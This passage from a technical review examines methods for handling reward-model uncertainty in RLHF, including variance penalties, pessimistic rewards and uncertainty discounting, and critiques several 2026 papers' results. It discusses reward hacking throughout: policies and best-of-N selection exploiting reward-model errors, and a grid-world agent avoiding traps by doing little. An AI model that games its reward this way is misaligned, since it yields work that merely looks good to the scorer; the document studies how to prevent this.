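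For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, the experiment used 80 policies trained with the ordinary penalty and 80 trained with the new one. The rewards for GPT-2 came from the ensemble of ten reward heads. The rewards for the other models came from a language model judge, which gave a range of plausible scores for each response.

| Policy and reward source | Worse than start, ordinary | Worse than start, variance-aware | Ratio of variances between policies |
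|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 29% | 5% | 6.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% | 9.0 |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% | 2.5 |

The average reward was practically the same under both penalties, so the benefit was greater consistency. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven reductions in risk are statistically significant. With 80 policies in each group, however, the three smallest reductions have one-sided p-values of about 0.2, while the other four are clearly significant.

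The new penalty may also have helped simply by being stronger. In the printed algorithm, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1, while the variance across the reward heads was typically about 4, and a judge's range of 20 points gives a variance of 33. A stronger penalty can make retrained policies more alike even if it isn't applied to the right responses. The equal average rewards are some evidence against this explanation, because a much stronger penalty should also have reduced the gains. Training with the ordinary penalty multiplied by the average variance would show whether strength alone explains the improvement.

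A decomposition would show whether σ² measures the uncertainty in the reward the policy trains on. The ten heads differ only in their seed. Suppose the data sample contributes 0.30 to a score's variance and the seed 0.20, as in the earlier nested design. The variance among the heads is then 0.20, but the policy trains on their average, whose variance over new data and new seeds is 0.30 + 0.20/10 = 0.32. If the data and seed contributed in the same proportions for every response, this mismatch would change only the strength of the penalty. If some scores depend mostly on the data and others on the seed, the penalty falls on the wrong responses. Training several groups of heads on different samples of the data would separate the two contributions with little extra computation, although heads on a frozen network can't show how retraining the whole network would change the scores.

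### Pessimistic rewards

Another approach lowers the uncertain scores themselves. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward from the case where an adversary can shift the reward distribution at a cost:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The expectation is over the uncertain reward r, and β sets the cost. A very large β gives the ensemble's mean, and a β close to zero gives its lowest score. If the reward is normally distributed, the formula becomes

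r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

With β = 1, a response with mean 5 and variance 4 gets a reward of 3, and one with mean 4 and variance 1 gets 3.5, so the less uncertain response ranks higher.

The normal formula can be too pessimistic. If eight reward models give a response 4 points and two give it 0, the exact formula with β = 0.4 gives 0.64, but the normal formula gives −0.36, which is below every score in the ensemble. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five models has a typical error of 71%. Their paper contains no language model experiments.

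The normal formula suits a Sobol decomposition because variances add. Its penalty splits into a part for each source and each interaction, so a developer could drop the part that averaging over seeds has already removed. This requires a decomposition for every response the policy writes. A surrogate that predicts the variance shares from features of the response might make that practical, but its errors would enter the reward.

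In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical responses, then subtract the network's prediction error from the reward model's score. They test this on best-of-N selection, which generates N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grows, the selected response is more likely to be one that scores highly because of an error in the reward model.

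| Accuracy with 512 responses | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, although the small network had trained only on GSM8K problems. On the other two, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked even better, so the penalty may have helped there mainly by reducing the influence of a poor reward model. This method has no ensemble, so there is no variance over training sources to divide. With only more scoring, a factorial test could instead show which features raise the penalty, and whether unusual formatting raises it even for correct answers.

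In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a range of scores and give less weight to responses with a wide range. On the half of a safety dataset's test cases with the narrowest ranges, the model's mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best alternative. The improvements on two other datasets were small. Pan and colleagues also mention less reward hacking in the abstract, but they report experiments only on the reward model and leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

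*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* comes closest to a decomposition, because it has separate terms for two sources. It divides the estimated value of an action by

1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)

where σ_m is the disagreement among value networks, σ_h is the disagreement among annotators, and λ, α and β are weights. In a grid world with tempting traps, this reduced trap visits from about 4,290 to 274, or by 93.6%. Mean reward also fell from 166 to 1.2, although reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so the agent may simply have avoided the traps by doing little. The annotators were simulated. Division also has the wrong effect on negative values: dividing −4 by 2 gives −2, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. With reward models whose zero point is arbitrary, this could easily happen.

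*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more cautious offline training, which keeps a policy closer to its starting point while it learns from a fixed dataset, can increase reward hacking when the policy later learns from new responses. Neither these methods nor a decomposition would correct an error that every reward model shares.

### What to report

A reviewer can judge a set of Sobol indices only if the report states:

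- the exact output, including any comparison response or reference action, and the prompts or states it covers
- how each input varied, whether the inputs were independent, and what stayed fixed, such as the pretrained network
- the number of trained models, how data and seeds were combined, and the estimator or surrogate, with its error on models left out of the fit
- the total variance in the output's own units, and how much of it the analysis leaves unattributed
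- first-order and total-order indices with confidence intervals, next to the values that pure noise would produce
- any check of the model's scores against trusted human judgements
- for each recommended purchase of data, its cost, the predicted fall in variance, and the result of retraining or a statement that nobody has tried it
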